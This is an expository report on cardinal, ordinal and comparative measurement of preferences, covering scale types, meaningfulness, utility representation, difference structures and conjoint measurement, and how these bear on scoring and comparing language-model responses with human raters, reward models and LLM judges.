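# Cardinal, ordinal and comparative measurement of preferences, and its use in evaluating AI outputs

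## What it means to measure a preference

Measuring preferences means recording what people like, and sometimes how much they like it, in a form that can be used in calculations. Economists use it to study consumers, and psychologists use it to study judgement. AI developers now apply the same methods to text. They collect people's judgements about what language models write, turn the judgements into numbers, and use the numbers to rank and train models.

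A person can express preferences by ranking options, comparing them two at a time and answering "more", "less" or "no difference", or giving each one a mark out of ten. All three kinds of answer can be recorded as numbers, but they contain different information. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, no calculation can determine from that order alone whether she prefers tea to coffee by more than she prefers coffee to cocoa. Recording her answers as 3, 2 and 1 makes the gaps look equal, even though she gave no information about their size.

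In this report, a prompt is the input that a user gives to a language model, and a response is the model's output. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates or compares the outputs of AI systems. A reward model is trained on human judgements to give each response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model further to produce responses with higher scores.

### Three answers about a drug dose

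Suppose that somebody asks a language model how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day, and that three responses come back. Response A is correct and clear. Response B is correct, with spelling errors. Response C is dangerously wrong. A reader compares them and prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. (The reader and all the numbers below are imaginary.)

Her preference relation records, for every pair of responses, which one she likes at least as much as the other. If she likes A at least as much as B, but does not like B at least as much as A, she strictly prefers A. If she likes each at least as much as the other, she is indifferent. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, require two properties of any ordering that is to support measurement. It must be connected, meaning that she can compare any two options. It must also be transitive, meaning that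 if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.

With those two properties and a finite list of options, we can number the options by preference. The least-liked option gets 1, the next one up gets 2, and so on, with tied options sharing a number. C gets 1, B gets 2 and A gets 3. This assignment is a utility function because one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the reader likes the first at least as much as the second. Measurement theorists call this a representation, because "greater than" among the numbers mirrors "better liked than" among the options. Despite its name, a utility function records preferences and need not refer to pleasure or usefulness.

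But 100, 98 and 0 would have fit the reader's ranking just as well, and so would 100, 10 and 0. The first set would imply that she thinks a spelling mistake is trivial compared with a dangerous dose, and the second that she thinks it is almost as bad. She only ranked the answers, without indicating how much better one was than another.

### How much freedom the numbers have

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divide the theory of measurement into two problems. The representation problem is to justify assigning numbers by showing that relations among the numbers match the relations observed among the things measured. The uniqueness problem is to work out which other assignments would serve equally well. A permissible transformation changes one adequate assignment into another, altering the numbers but preserving everything the measurement established. For example, *Statistics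 and Theory of Measurement* (1996) points out that inches and centimetres are equally legitimate units of length. Multiplying a length in inches by 2.54 converts it to centimetres without losing any information. For the reader's order, any relabelling that keeps higher numbers higher is permissible, so many other assignments would serve equally well.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens turned this freedom into a classification that researchers still use. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he was replying to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. According to Luce and Suppes, the physicist Norman Campbell was on the sceptical side. He held that measurement needs an operation like laying rods end to end, and that psychology has no such operation.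 Preferences also lack one, since nobody can lay a liking for A end to end with a liking for B. Stevens answered that there are several kinds of measurement, and that we can identify each kind by which changes leave the numbers as useful as before.

Stevens named four kinds of scale. On a nominal scale the numbers serve only as names, like those on football players' shirts, and can be reassigned freely as long as different players have different numbers. An ordinal scale represents only order. His example is the hardness of minerals, where the numbers can be replaced by any others that preserve the order. An interval scale also represents the relative sizes of differences. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales of temperature, and converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5, add 32) changes the unit and the zero, both of which are arbitrary. In general, x may become ax + b,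 with a positive. A ratio scale, such as length, has a natural zero, so only the unit is arbitrary, and x may become ax, again with a positive.

Each successive scale on this list permits fewer transformations, so its numbers carry more information. Stevens also inferred a scale's type from the transformations it tolerates. If a scale still serves its purpose after its values are squared or cubed, it is not an interval scale.

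The type of scale depends on the measurement procedure, and one quantity can be measured on several types. The Mohs scale of hardness is ordinal because its scratch test shows only which minerals can scratch which. Other hardness tests, such as the Brinell and Vickers tests, allow a ratio scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science* explain. So there is little point in asking whether preference is ordinal or cardinal before describing how it was recorded.

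### When a statement about the numbers means anything

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it. A meaningful statement in this technical sense can be false, but its truth or falsity must not depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppes had already required the same of empirical hypotheses in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959).

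The claim that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as one at 30, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, fails the test. In Fahrenheit the readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6, because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. The claim that January was warmer on average than February passes. If every reading x becomes kx + l, with k positive, then every mean m becomes km + l, and the higher mean stays higher.

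Suppes and Zinnes show that whether a statement is meaningful on a given scale depends on the whole statement, not just on whether it involves an operation such as addition. On an interval scale, the claim that two readings add up to more than a third is meaningless. If the readings are 1, 2 and 2, the claim is true, because 1 + 2 is greater than 2. An interval scale permits lowering every reading by one, and the claim then becomes that 0 + 1 is greater than 1, which is false. Comparing two means also involves adding, but it is meaningful on an interval scale because the changes the scale permits do not affect whether the comparison is true.

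The test can also be applied to the drug question. One model always returns B, and another returns A half the time and C the other half. Which has the higher average utility?

| Numbers for A, B, C | Average of the model that always returns B | Average of the model that returns A or C equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 100, 98, 0 | 98 | 50 |
| 100, 10, 0 | 10 | 50 |

Depending on the row, the models tie, the steady one wins easily, or the erratic one wins easily. Every row is a permissible relabelling of the same order, so the reader's order doesn't determine which model has the higher average. If 100, 98 and 0 had instead come from a procedure that yields an interval scale, the only permissible changes would be to the zero and the unit. For instance, halving the numbers and subtracting 20 gives 30, 29 and −20. The steady model then averages 29 and the erratic one 5, so the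 steady model is still ahead, as it would be after any other permissible change.

Stevens was fairly relaxed about how strictly to apply this. He wrote that means and standard deviations strictly have no place on an ordinal scale, but that psychologists used them all the time, often fruitfully, and that outlawing the practice would do little good. He added that such averages are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. The error is small where the steps are roughly even, but with a drug dose the step from B down to C may be many times the step from A down to B, and scoring the answers 3, 2 and 1 makes the two steps equal.

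Suppes and Zinnes describe a stricter view, held by some theorists, that a calculation is legitimate only if each mathematical operation in it corresponds to a known physical one. That view would rule out averaging utilities, for the same reason that worried Campbell. Suppes and Zinnes's own definition depends only on how unique the numbers are, so it permits averages wherever a procedure produces an interval scale. They also allow that invariance may be necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient. A necessary condition is enough to rule out the averages in the table. The wider theory remains in dispute. Rizza (2025) argues that philosophers do not yet understand it adequately, partly because recent evaluations detach it from the scientific work around it. The reversal in the table is arithmetic and does not depend on that dispute.

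### Where comparative judgements fit

Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, philosophers of science writing around 1950, distinguished kinds of concepts instead of scales. Classificatory concepts sort things into classes, comparative concepts relate one thing to another, and quantitative concepts assign numbers. Carnap's examples are "warm", "warmer" and "temperature". For responses about drugs, "dangerous" is classificatory, "more dangerous than" is comparative, and an estimate of poisonings per thousand readers is quantitative.

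Comparative indexing of preferences marks one option as more preferred, less preferred or indifferent relative to another. It uses a comparative concept, which Hempel built from two relations, one for things that are level and one for things that come before others. For preferences, these relations are indifference and strict preference, and neither requires numbers. Ordinal numbers can represent the judgements if they are connected and transitive, but a person's judgements may not be. Somebody can answer "more", "less" or "no difference" about every pair of responses without having a consistent order. Someone who writes out a ranking cannot show this inconsistency, because a list has only one order.

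### Three uses of "cardinal"

In this subject, people use "cardinal", the opposite of "ordinal", to mean three things. It can mean an interval scale, as when Suppes and Zinnes list cardinal utility with temperature and calendar dates. It can mean data about strength of preference, such as a reader's report that A is slightly better than B and B is far better than C. It can also mean any numerical score, such as 7 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C.

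A numerical score may be only ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Comparing the gaps between options adds some information. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, and reports that B beats C by more than A beats B, this rules out scores of 100, 10 and 0. But it still fits 100, 98 and 0, where the lower gap is 49 times the upper gap, and 100, 60 and 0, where it is one and a half times. The report therefore doesn't fix the ratio between the gaps, as an interval scale would.

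People's choices can yield an interval scale even if they never say how strong their preferences are. Choices between gambles can do this. Repeated comparisons can also give scores whose differences are informative under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores.

In the rest of this report, "cardinal utility" refers only to utility measured on an interval scale. "Strength of preference" refers to judgements of how much better one option is than another. "Scores" and "ratings" are the marks that a person or an LLM judge writes down, and neither term implies a particular type of scale.

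### Five things people do with utility numbers

How much information a set of numbers must contain depends on its use. You need very little to choose the best response, but adding up different people's preferences requires a lot.

| Use | In the drug example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best option | Send A, not B or C | An order |
| Averaging over prompts or chances | Compare a model that always returns B with one that returns A or C equally often | A common unit of difference |
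| Saying how much better | "B beats C by 49 times as much as A beats B" | A common unit of difference |
| Accepting or rejecting | Send A or B, withhold C | A reference point placed in the same order |
| Adding over people | Total the numbers of two readers | Units comparable between persons |

Comparing models by their average score over several prompts requires a common unit across prompts, as well as an interval scale for each one. Suppose model X beats model Y by 2 units on the drug question and loses to it by 3 units on a request for a poem. Y has the higher average. But if nothing ties the unit for poems to the unit for drug doses, we may halve all the poem scores. X then loses the poem by only 1.5 units and has the higher average. The zero points can differ between prompts, because moving one shifts both models' scores equally.

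An interval scale can show how much better one option is than another relative to other differences on the scale, but it can't support a claim like "B is 98 per cent as good as A". If A, B and C score 100, 98 and 0, the step from B to C is 49 times the step from A to B, and it is still 49 times as large when the scores are rescaled to 30, 29 and −20. The percentages change because they depend on an arbitrary zero. After rescaling, B is about 97 per cent as good as A, and C has gone from 0 per cent to about minus 67.

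An ordinal ranking is enough for accepting or rejecting responses, as it is for choosing between them, provided it includes one more option to mark what is good enough. Let R be a response that declines to give a dose and sends the user to a pharmacist. If the reader ranks R below B and above C, then A and B are worth sending and C is not. Luce and Suppes describe the same device in the theory of gambles, where a special outcome, no change from the status quo, separates gains from losses. Suppose A, B, R and C have the numbers 3, 2, 0 and −1. Cubing these gives 27, 8, 0 and −1, which changes the relative sizes of the gaps but keeps the order, so the decisions stay the same. An interval scale without a reference point can't determine which responses to send. Scores of 100, 98 and 0 for A, B and C are compatible with sending all three or none.

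Adding preferences across people requires a comparison that no single person's preferences contain. If one reader prefers A to B by 1 unit on her interval scale, and another prefers B to A by 2 units on his, the total favours B. But her scale has no natural unit, so we can multiply all her numbers by 3, and then the total favours A. Shifting her zero would not change the result, because it adds the same amount to every option's total. For the total to be meaningful, one unit must represent the same strength of preference for both readers. Their answers about A, B and C cannot establish this on their own, however careful they are.

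## Rankings: what an order alone can support

Numbering options from the least liked upwards, as with the three responses about painkillers, works for any finite list. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) prove this in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* by removing the least-liked options in rounds and giving each option the number of the round in which it is removed.

Each round removes the least-liked option, so the order must be complete (also called connected) and transitive. If A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, there is no least-liked option to remove.

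People's answers are often intransitive, and no utility function can reproduce answers that contain a circle. Osborne and Rubinstein invited readers to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, which takes 36 questions. By April 2018 they had about 1,300 sets of answers, and only 15 per cent had no violations of transitivity. The median respondent was inconsistent on 6 of the 84 possible sets of three packages. A quarter of respondents were inconsistent about three weekends in Paris, two of which were the same package with its features listed in a different order. Almost everyone was indifferent between those two, but many compared them differently with the third. The 15 per cent figure doesn't estimate how consistent people are in general, because the questionnaire was long and tiring, and the book presents it as a setting in which most people will give some inconsistent answers.

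### Orders over infinitely many options

Numbers can also represent a ranking of infinitely many options, as long as the options can be listed as a first, a second, and so on. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, takes the options one at a time and gives each a number that fits among those already assigned. Whole numbers may not be enough, as in an exercise by Osborne and Rubinstein about a person who prefers every even number to every odd one, and otherwise prefers larger numbers. Infinitely many odd numbers, each better than the last, rank below 2, so no whole number is high enough to be the value of 2. Fractions solve the problem if each odd number n gets the value 1 − 1/n, which is always below 1, and each even number keeps its own value.

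Every possible written response can go on such a list, shortest first, because a text is a finite string of characters from a finite set. Any complete and transitive order over all the responses a language model could write therefore has a utility function.

The method fails for some orders over a continuum. Suppose each option has two features, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1. Someone compares options by the first feature and uses the second only to break ties, so she prefers (0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.9). Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. It is complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent it.

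To see why, assume it has one, and call it u. For every value x of the first feature, she prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0), with a gap between them. The gaps for different values of x can't overlap, because a higher x beats a lower one whatever the second feature is. Every gap contains a fraction, so every x between 0 and 1 has a fraction of its own. We can put all the fractions on an endless list, so we could list every x too. But Georg Cantor proved that no list can hold all the numbers between 0 and 1, so u can't exist.

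Osborne and Rubinstein credit this example to the economist Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954. The general condition, often linked to his name, is that the order must have a countable order-dense subset. This means there is a list of reference options, possibly endless, such that whenever the person prefers one option to another, some option on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. If someone prefers larger numbers, the fractions can serve as the list, since there is a fraction between any two numbers. The lexicographic order would need a separate reference option for every x, which is too many even for an endless list.

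With finitely many options, a utility function can represent even a lexicographic preference. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a customer who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. Multiplying the row number by 50, subtracting the column number and adding 1 gives her 2,000 seats the utilities 1 to 2,000. Mandler (2020) argues in *The lexicographic method in preference theory* that the existence of a utility function is a crude test of how easy a preference is to represent, and he proposes counting the yes-or-no criteria needed to state it. His argument is reasonable, since "first feature, then second" is an easy rule to state and follow.

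### Why economists settled for an order

Alfred Marshall, Léon Walras and Francis Edgeworth, leading economists of the late nineteenth century, treated utility as a quantity that anyone with enough facts could measure. Vilfredo Pareto abandoned this view in the early twentieth century, arguing that people's behaviour reveals only the order of their preferences. We can number a shopper's five levels of preference 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing she does in a shop can show that one series is right and the other wrong. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, count Pareto's argument among his most important contributions.

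Pareto had built much of his theory before he saw this, and he never rebuilt it. Hicks and Allen took on that task by replacing marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of a good, with the marginal rate of substitution. This is the amount of one good that would exactly make up for losing a small unit of another. If two pears would make up for the loss of one apple, her rate is two pears per apple. The rate depends only on which baskets she likes equally well, so relabelling the levels does not change it.

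It is also enough to explain what she buys. If apples and pears cost the same, she gains by giving up a pear for an apple, and she keeps trading until her rate equals the ratio of the prices. Hicks and Allen derived the effects of changes in price and income in this way, including the unusual case in which poor households buy less bread when it gets cheaper. This analysis assumes that the shopper knows what she will get, so it does not cover choices between gambles.

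Hicks and Allen had to give up several familiar ideas, including diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. If we number a shopper's utility levels for zero, one, two and three apples as 0, 10, 15 and 17, each apple adds less than the last, but if we number them 0, 1, 4 and 9, each adds more. Both sets of numbers fit the same order, so the order can't show whether her marginal utility diminishes. Hicks and Allen instead assumed that the more apples she has traded for pears, the more pears she will want in exchange for the next apple. This assumption can be checked using only her ranking of baskets of apples and pears.

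Another loss was Edgeworth and Pareto's test for complementary goods, by which bread and butter are complementary if having more butter raises the marginal utility of bread. Suppose one unit of each together has utility 1, a second unit of either raises this to 2, and a second unit of both raises it to 4. The second unit of bread then adds 1 when there is one unit of butter and 2 when there are two, so the goods are complementary. But if we relabel 4 as 3, it adds 1 in both cases, and the goods are independent. If we relabel 4 as 2.5, they are competing goods. Hicks and Allen found a replacement that requires a third good. By their definition, bread and butter are complementary if swapping some of the third good for bread makes butter more valuable relative to what is left of the third good.

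Giving up measurable utility also threatened theories of taxation that relied on it. Edgeworth thought this was a reason to keep assuming that utility is measurable. Hicks and Allen answered that, with an explicit ethical assumption, those theories could survive as special cases of a wider theory. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, Pareto strongly opposed comparing utility levels across people.

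### What survives relabelling

Evaluators of AI systems usually want to summarise many judgements in one number. Suppose two systems, P and Q, each answer three prompts, and a reader places all six responses on one ordinal scale. P's responses get levels 1, 1 and 5, and Q's get 2, 2 and 2. Only the order of the levels matters, so we can relabel level 5 as 3.

| Summary | P and Q with levels 1, 2, 5 | P and Q with 5 relabelled as 3 | Which is higher |
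|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 5 and 2 | 3 and 2 | P, under every relabelling |
| Median | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Q, under every relabelling |
| Worst response | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | Q, under every relabelling |
| Mean | 2.33 and 2 | 1.67 and 2 | Depends on the labels |

The best, median and worst responses stay the same under any numbering that preserves the order, as does any other percentile that picks out an actual response. But if a percentile is calculated by averaging two neighbouring results, as the median of an even number of results usually is, renumbering can change which set ranks higher. Results of 1 and 5 have a conventional median of 3, which is higher than the median of 2 and 2. Relabelling 5 as 2.5 preserves the order but lowers the first median to 1.75, which is below 2. Taking the lower of the two middle results as the median avoids this.

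Like means, the sizes of differences depend on the labels, and an order fixes only their signs. In the original labels, the step from 2 to 5 is three times the step from 1 to 2, but after the relabelling the two steps are equal.

Relabelling also doesn't change the number of prompts on which each system does better. If we pair the results in the order given, Q wins two prompts out of three. But with three systems, such counts can produce a cycle in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Kenneth Arrow's theorem shows that many other ways of combining orders also have problems.

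### When one mean is higher under every labelling

The means of P and Q change places because of the sizes of two steps. Think of every response as starting at the lowest level and climbing. Each step adds its size to a system's mean, multiplied by the share of the system's responses that climb it. All of Q's responses climb the step from 1 to 2, and a third of P's do. None of Q's climb the step from 2 to 5, and a third of P's do. If g is the size of the lower step and h the size of the upper one, then

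mean of P − mean of Q = (1/3 − 1)g + (1/3 − 0)h = (h − 2g)/3.

P has the higher mean exactly when the upper step is more than twice the lower. With the original labels, the lower step is 1 and the upper step is 3, so P leads. With the new labels, both steps are 1, so Q leads. The reader's order does not determine which result is right.

The calculation also shows when an order is enough to determine which system has the higher mean. Suppose one system has at least as large a share of its responses above every step as the other, and a larger share above at least one. Then every term in the sum is zero or positive, and at least one is positive, so that system has the higher mean whatever the sizes of the steps. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. If each system leads at some step, as P and Q do, we can give either one the higher mean by making a step where it leads large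 enough.

If two systems have the same number of responses, you can quickly check for dominance by sorting each system's results and comparing worst with worst, next with next, and so on. A third system, S, with results 2, 2 and 5, dominates P, with 1, 1 and 5, because each of S's sorted results is at least as high as P's in the same place. S also dominates Q. S's mean is 3 under the original labels and 2.33 under the new ones, higher than P's and Q's both times.

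S dominates P even though P may do better on the third prompt, with 5 against 2. This conclusion is valid only because the reader placed the responses to all the prompts on one scale. If she had ranked the responses to each prompt separately, we could relabel each prompt's scores separately and widen the gap on the third until P had the higher mean. With separate rankings, a system is guaranteed a higher mean only if it does at least as well on every prompt and better on at least one.

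### From ranked items to bundles

We can also use a ranking of single items to infer some preferences between sets of them. Suppose someone ranks four books and may take two on holiday. If the value of each book to her doesn't depend on which other book she takes, swapping a book for one she ranks higher always improves the pair. So she must prefer her first and second choices to her third and fourth, and her first and third to her second and fourth.

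We cannot tell from her ranking whether she prefers her first and fourth choices to her second and third, because moving from one pair to the other makes one book worse and the other better. If her utilities for the books, from best to worst, are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the first and fourth have the higher total, 11 to 5. If they are 10, 9, 8 and 1, the second and third do, 17 to 11.

The comparisons that follow from her ranking make up its responsive set extension. For bundles of equal size, this is stochastic dominance again, so one bundle ranks above another exactly when its total utility is higher under every numbering that fits the order. If she wants every book, adding one to a bundle also improves it. The method depends on each book's value being independent of the others in the bundle. If her third choice is the sequel to her first, the two may be worth more together than the sum of their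 separate values.

Kemp and Grace, in *Can Ordinal Utility Exist?*, use a similar gap to question ordinal utility itself. They imagine choosing between restaurants when you know only how they rank on price and on quality. A restaurant that is both cheaper and better wins, but if one is cheaper and the other is better, you can't choose from the two rankings alone. When the two features are uncorrelated, only half of all pairs can be compared, and each further feature usually lowers the share. They conclude that if we build utility from features, we end up with either an interval scale or a very incomplete order. The argument applies to someone who tries to calculate an overall order from separate ones, but not to a diner who can compare two restaurants directly and say which she prefers.

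### Choosing the best of several responses

A developer can have a language model write several responses to a prompt and send the user only the best one. Choosing the best response requires only an order. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that any finite set has at least one best member if the order is complete and transitive. If a reward model supplies the order by scoring the responses, we can cube the scores or apply any other increasing function, even a different one for each prompt, without changing which response scores highest. Averaging rewards over prompts requires more than an order.

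Kemp and Grace note that people find it difficult to rank more than about ten things, and that the number of comparisons needed to sort n items grows at a rate between n log n and n², depending on the method. In one of their experiments, 26 people had to rank 20 photographs by artistic merit, seeing each only once. Sixteen began by giving the photographs grades or categories, and only eight ranked them from the start. Kemp and Grace infer that ranking often relies on interval-scale judgements. But the grades may only have been a memory aid, and people can sort by grades without treating the steps between them as equal.

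Finding the best of 16 responses takes far fewer judgements than ranking them all. Comparing every pair takes 120 judgements, while a knock-out takes 15, because each judgement eliminates one response. But the knock-out relies on the reader's preferences being transitive. If a reader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then C wins a knock-out that starts with A against B, and A wins one that starts with B against C.

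## Comparing differences and trade-offs

The comparative judgement "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D" uses no numbers, but it compares two pairs of options instead of two options. If a reader can make enough such judgements, and they are consistent with one another, they yield an interval scale.

Even one such judgement can answer a question that an order leaves open. In the painkiller example, the reader's order of A, B and C didn't determine whether a model that always returns B has a higher average utility than one that returns A or C equally often. Suppose she adds that she prefers B to C more than she prefers A to B. If differences in utility match her judgement, then

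u(B) − u(C) > u(A) − u(B), and so u(B) > (u(A) + u(C))/2.

The right-hand side is the erratic model's average, so the steady model is ahead whatever the exact numbers are. But if the erratic model returned A three times out of four, her judgement would not be enough to tell which model is ahead. With A at 100 and C at 0, the erratic model would average 75, and we know only that B is above 50.

### The axioms of a difference structure

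According to *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019), Ragnar Frisch seems to have been the first economist to study such comparisons formally, in 1926. Oskar Lange brought them into the debate about Pareto in 1934. He distinguished the assumption that a person can rank situations from the assumption that she can also rank changes between them, and argued that the second assumption makes utility measurable. Diminishing marginal utility also requires this assumption, since "the second apple adds less than the first" compares two changes.

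An order over changes does not by itself guarantee an interval scale, because the changes may not fit together as differences between numbers do. Franz Alt published the first axioms that guarantee one in 1936, and Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet published another set in 1955. The version below follows *Foundations of Measurement* (1971), by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Suppes and Amos Tversky. Here ab ≿ cd means that the person prefers a to b at least as much as she prefers c to d. If cd ≿ ab also holds, the two differences are equal, written ab ~ cd.

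| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | ab ≿ cd or cd ≿ ab; if ab ≿ cd and cd ≿ ef, then ab ≿ ef | She can compare any two differences, and her comparisons are transitive |
| Reversal | If ab ≿ cd, then dc ≿ ba | Turning both pairs round reverses the comparison |
| Concatenation | If ab ≿ a′b′ and bc ≿ b′c′, then ac ≿ a′c′ | Joining two larger steps gives a larger step than joining two smaller ones |
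| Solvability | If ab ≿ cd ≿ aa, then some x and y exist with ax ~ cd and yb ~ cd | Options exist that mark off a smaller step inside a larger one, from either end |
| Archimedean | If equal, non-zero steps all fit inside one fixed difference, there are finitely many of them | Enough small steps will exceed any large one |

If her judgements satisfy all five axioms, there is a utility function u such that ab ≿ cd exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d). Any other function with this property has the form ku + l, with k positive.

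Differences between numbers always satisfy every axiom in the table except solvability, which depends on what options exist. The Archimedean axiom rules out some preferences that people might seriously hold. Suppose each extra spelling mistake makes a response worse by the same amount, but no number of mistakes could make a response with the correct dose as bad as one with the wrong dose. No single scale of ordinary numbers can represent both kinds of difference, because enough equal steps on such a scale will exceed any gap.

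### Building a scale from equal steps

Suppose a reader has four responses, with *a* the worst and *d* the best. She judges that the step from *a* to *b* equals the step from *b* to *c*, and that the step from *c* to *d* equals the step from *a* to *c*. We can choose any zero and unit, so let *a* be 0 and *b* be 1. Then *c* is 2, because it is one more equal step up. The step from *c* to *d* equals the step from *a* to *c*, which is 2, so *d* is 4.

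If we had started with 10 for a and 13 for b, the same judgements would have given 16 for c and 22 for d. On both scales, the step from c to d is twice the step from a to b. Squaring 0, 1, 2 and 4 gives 0, 1, 4 and 16, which preserves the order but makes the step from b to c three times the step from a to b. The reader judged those two steps equal, so squaring is not a permissible transformation.

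The responses a, b and c form a standard sequence, a series in which each option is the same step above the last. Building one is close to the operation Norman Campbell thought psychology lacked, because we can start a new step where the last one stopped and check that the two are equal.

The four responses received exact numbers because the reader reported two exact ties. Most responses will fall between the marks of a sequence, so we need more responses to locate them. Suppose the worst response is at 0, the best is at 100, and we want to place a response m. We look for a response that splits the range into two equal steps, which puts it at 50, and ask the reader whether she prefers m to it. If she does, we look for one that splits the upper half equally, at 75, and ask again. Five rounds narrow m's value to a range of about 3 units, but each round needs a response exactly at the midpoint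 of the remaining range.

Solvability is the assumption that these extra options exist. Gerasimou points out that it in effect requires infinitely many of them. A finite set can satisfy the axioms only if neighbouring options are equally spaced, so the theorem is almost useless for finite sets. Even a, b, c and d violate solvability, because no response is one unit above c.

If the set of responses is finite and no two differences are judged equal, each judgement gives only an inequality between differences in utility. If any utility function satisfies all the inequalities, usually many do, and they need not be rescalings of one another, so the resulting scale is somewhere between ordinal and interval. In 1964 Dana Scott stated the exact condition for such a function to exist on a finite set. His axiom, called cancellation, rules out comparisons that contradict each other when added up. Luce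 and Suppes complained that there was no simple way to summarise what the axiom implies about people's choices.

A computer can still use these inequalities to rank options. *Building a Set of Additive Value Functions Representing a Reference Preorder* (Figueira, Greco and Slowinski, 2007) presents GRIP, a method for doing this when people judge the options on several criteria. The person compares only the options and differences she feels sure about, and GRIP keeps every utility function of a certain form that fits her answers instead of selecting one. A conclusion is necessary if it holds for all of these functions and possible if it holds for at least one. In the painkiller example, the steady model necessarily beats the one that returns A half the time, but only possibly beats the one that returns A three times out of four.

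### Fixing the spacing with trade-offs

If the options have attributes that a person will trade against each other, we can also build a scale without asking about strength of preference, using a method called additive conjoint measurement. *Modelling Preferences* (Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues, 2015) traces the method to Gérard Debreu's work in economics in 1960 and to Luce and John Tukey's in psychology in 1964.

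Suppose responses differ only in accuracy and clarity. We show the reader a response with one factual error and clarity c₀, and ask how clear a response with two errors would have to be for her to like it equally well. Call her answer c₁. Next we raise the clarity of the one-error response to c₁ and repeat the question, and she answers c₂. If her utility for a response is f(errors) + g(clarity), her two answers mean that

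f(1) + g(c₀) = f(2) + g(c₁), and f(1) + g(c₁) = f(2) + g(c₂).

So g(c₁) − g(c₀) and g(c₂) − g(c₁) both equal f(1) − f(2). The three levels of clarity are equally spaced in value, and each step up is worth as much as avoiding the second error. To establish this, the reader only had to say when she liked two whole responses equally well.

Bouyssou and colleagues work through a longer sequence, with invented answers, for a student buying a sports car. They ask what improvement in acceleration would make a car costing €17,500 as attractive to him as one costing €16,500. The student would pay the extra €1,000 to cut the acceleration time from 29.5 seconds to 29.2, from 29.2 to 28.9, or from 28.9 to 28.7. At the slow end of the range, he would want a cut of a full second, from 31 to 30, for the same money. Equal reductions in time therefore don't have equal value to him, since the one-second cut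 is worth only as much as the 0.2-second cut from 28.9 to 28.7.

This method requires complete and transitive preferences, as well as independence. If two responses are equally clear, making both clearer by the same amount must not change which one the reader prefers, and the same must hold for accuracy. Preferences about drug advice could easily violate independence. Clear writing improves a correct answer, but it may make a dangerous answer worse, because more people will understand it and follow it. The value of clarity then depends on accuracy, and a sum of separate values for clarity and accuracy cannot represent the reader's preferences.

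With only two attributes, Luce and Tukey needed a stronger condition, called double cancellation. If she likes (a, x) at least as much as (b, y), and (b, z) at least as much as (c, x), she must like (a, z) at least as much as (c, y). This follows if the value of each response is the sum of the values of its two attributes, because when the two inequalities are added, the values of b and x appear on both sides and cancel. The theory also requires a rich enough set of levels on each attribute, for the same reason that difference structures require a rich set of options.

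When these conditions hold, f and g may have different zeros, but they must share a unit. If we double f, we must also double g to keep the trade-offs the same. The shared unit lets us compare a step in clarity with a step in accuracy.

This is consistent with Hicks and Allen's result that an order over baskets can't establish diminishing marginal utility. The order over whole responses still allows any increasing relabelling. For example, we could replace every total f + g with 2 to the power of f + g, so that totals of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2 and 4. The new numbers fit the same preferences, but the values of the attributes now multiply instead of adding. The spacing is fixed only once we decide to represent preferences by a sum. The steps on that scale may match the differences in strength of preference the reader would report, but the trade-offs alone can't show that they do.

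### Whether choices can reveal a difference

Many economists have accepted only choices as evidence of preference, and comparisons of differences seem to lack such evidence. If someone picks A over B and C over D, we learn which option they prefer in each pair but not which preference is stronger.

One way to compare differences in preference is to offer a choice between improvements. Suppose a model returns B to one prompt and D to another, and the reader can either replace B with A or replace D with C. If she replaces B, she has chosen the pair A and D over the pair C and B. If we also assume, as conjoint measurement does, that the value of each response doesn't depend on the other, then u(A) + u(D) > u(C) + u(B), or equivalently u(A) − u(B) > u(C) − u(D). Choices between gambles can also yield an interval scale, though Gerasimou notes that they mix strength of preference with attitudes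 to risk.

Another reply is to accept evidence other than choices. Gerasimou lists survey answers, willingness to pay, the effort people make to get what they prefer, brain activity and the speed of their choices. People are thought to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* (2024) argues for using speed because it is easy to record, whereas rating scales and sliders complicate the interface and demand more thought.

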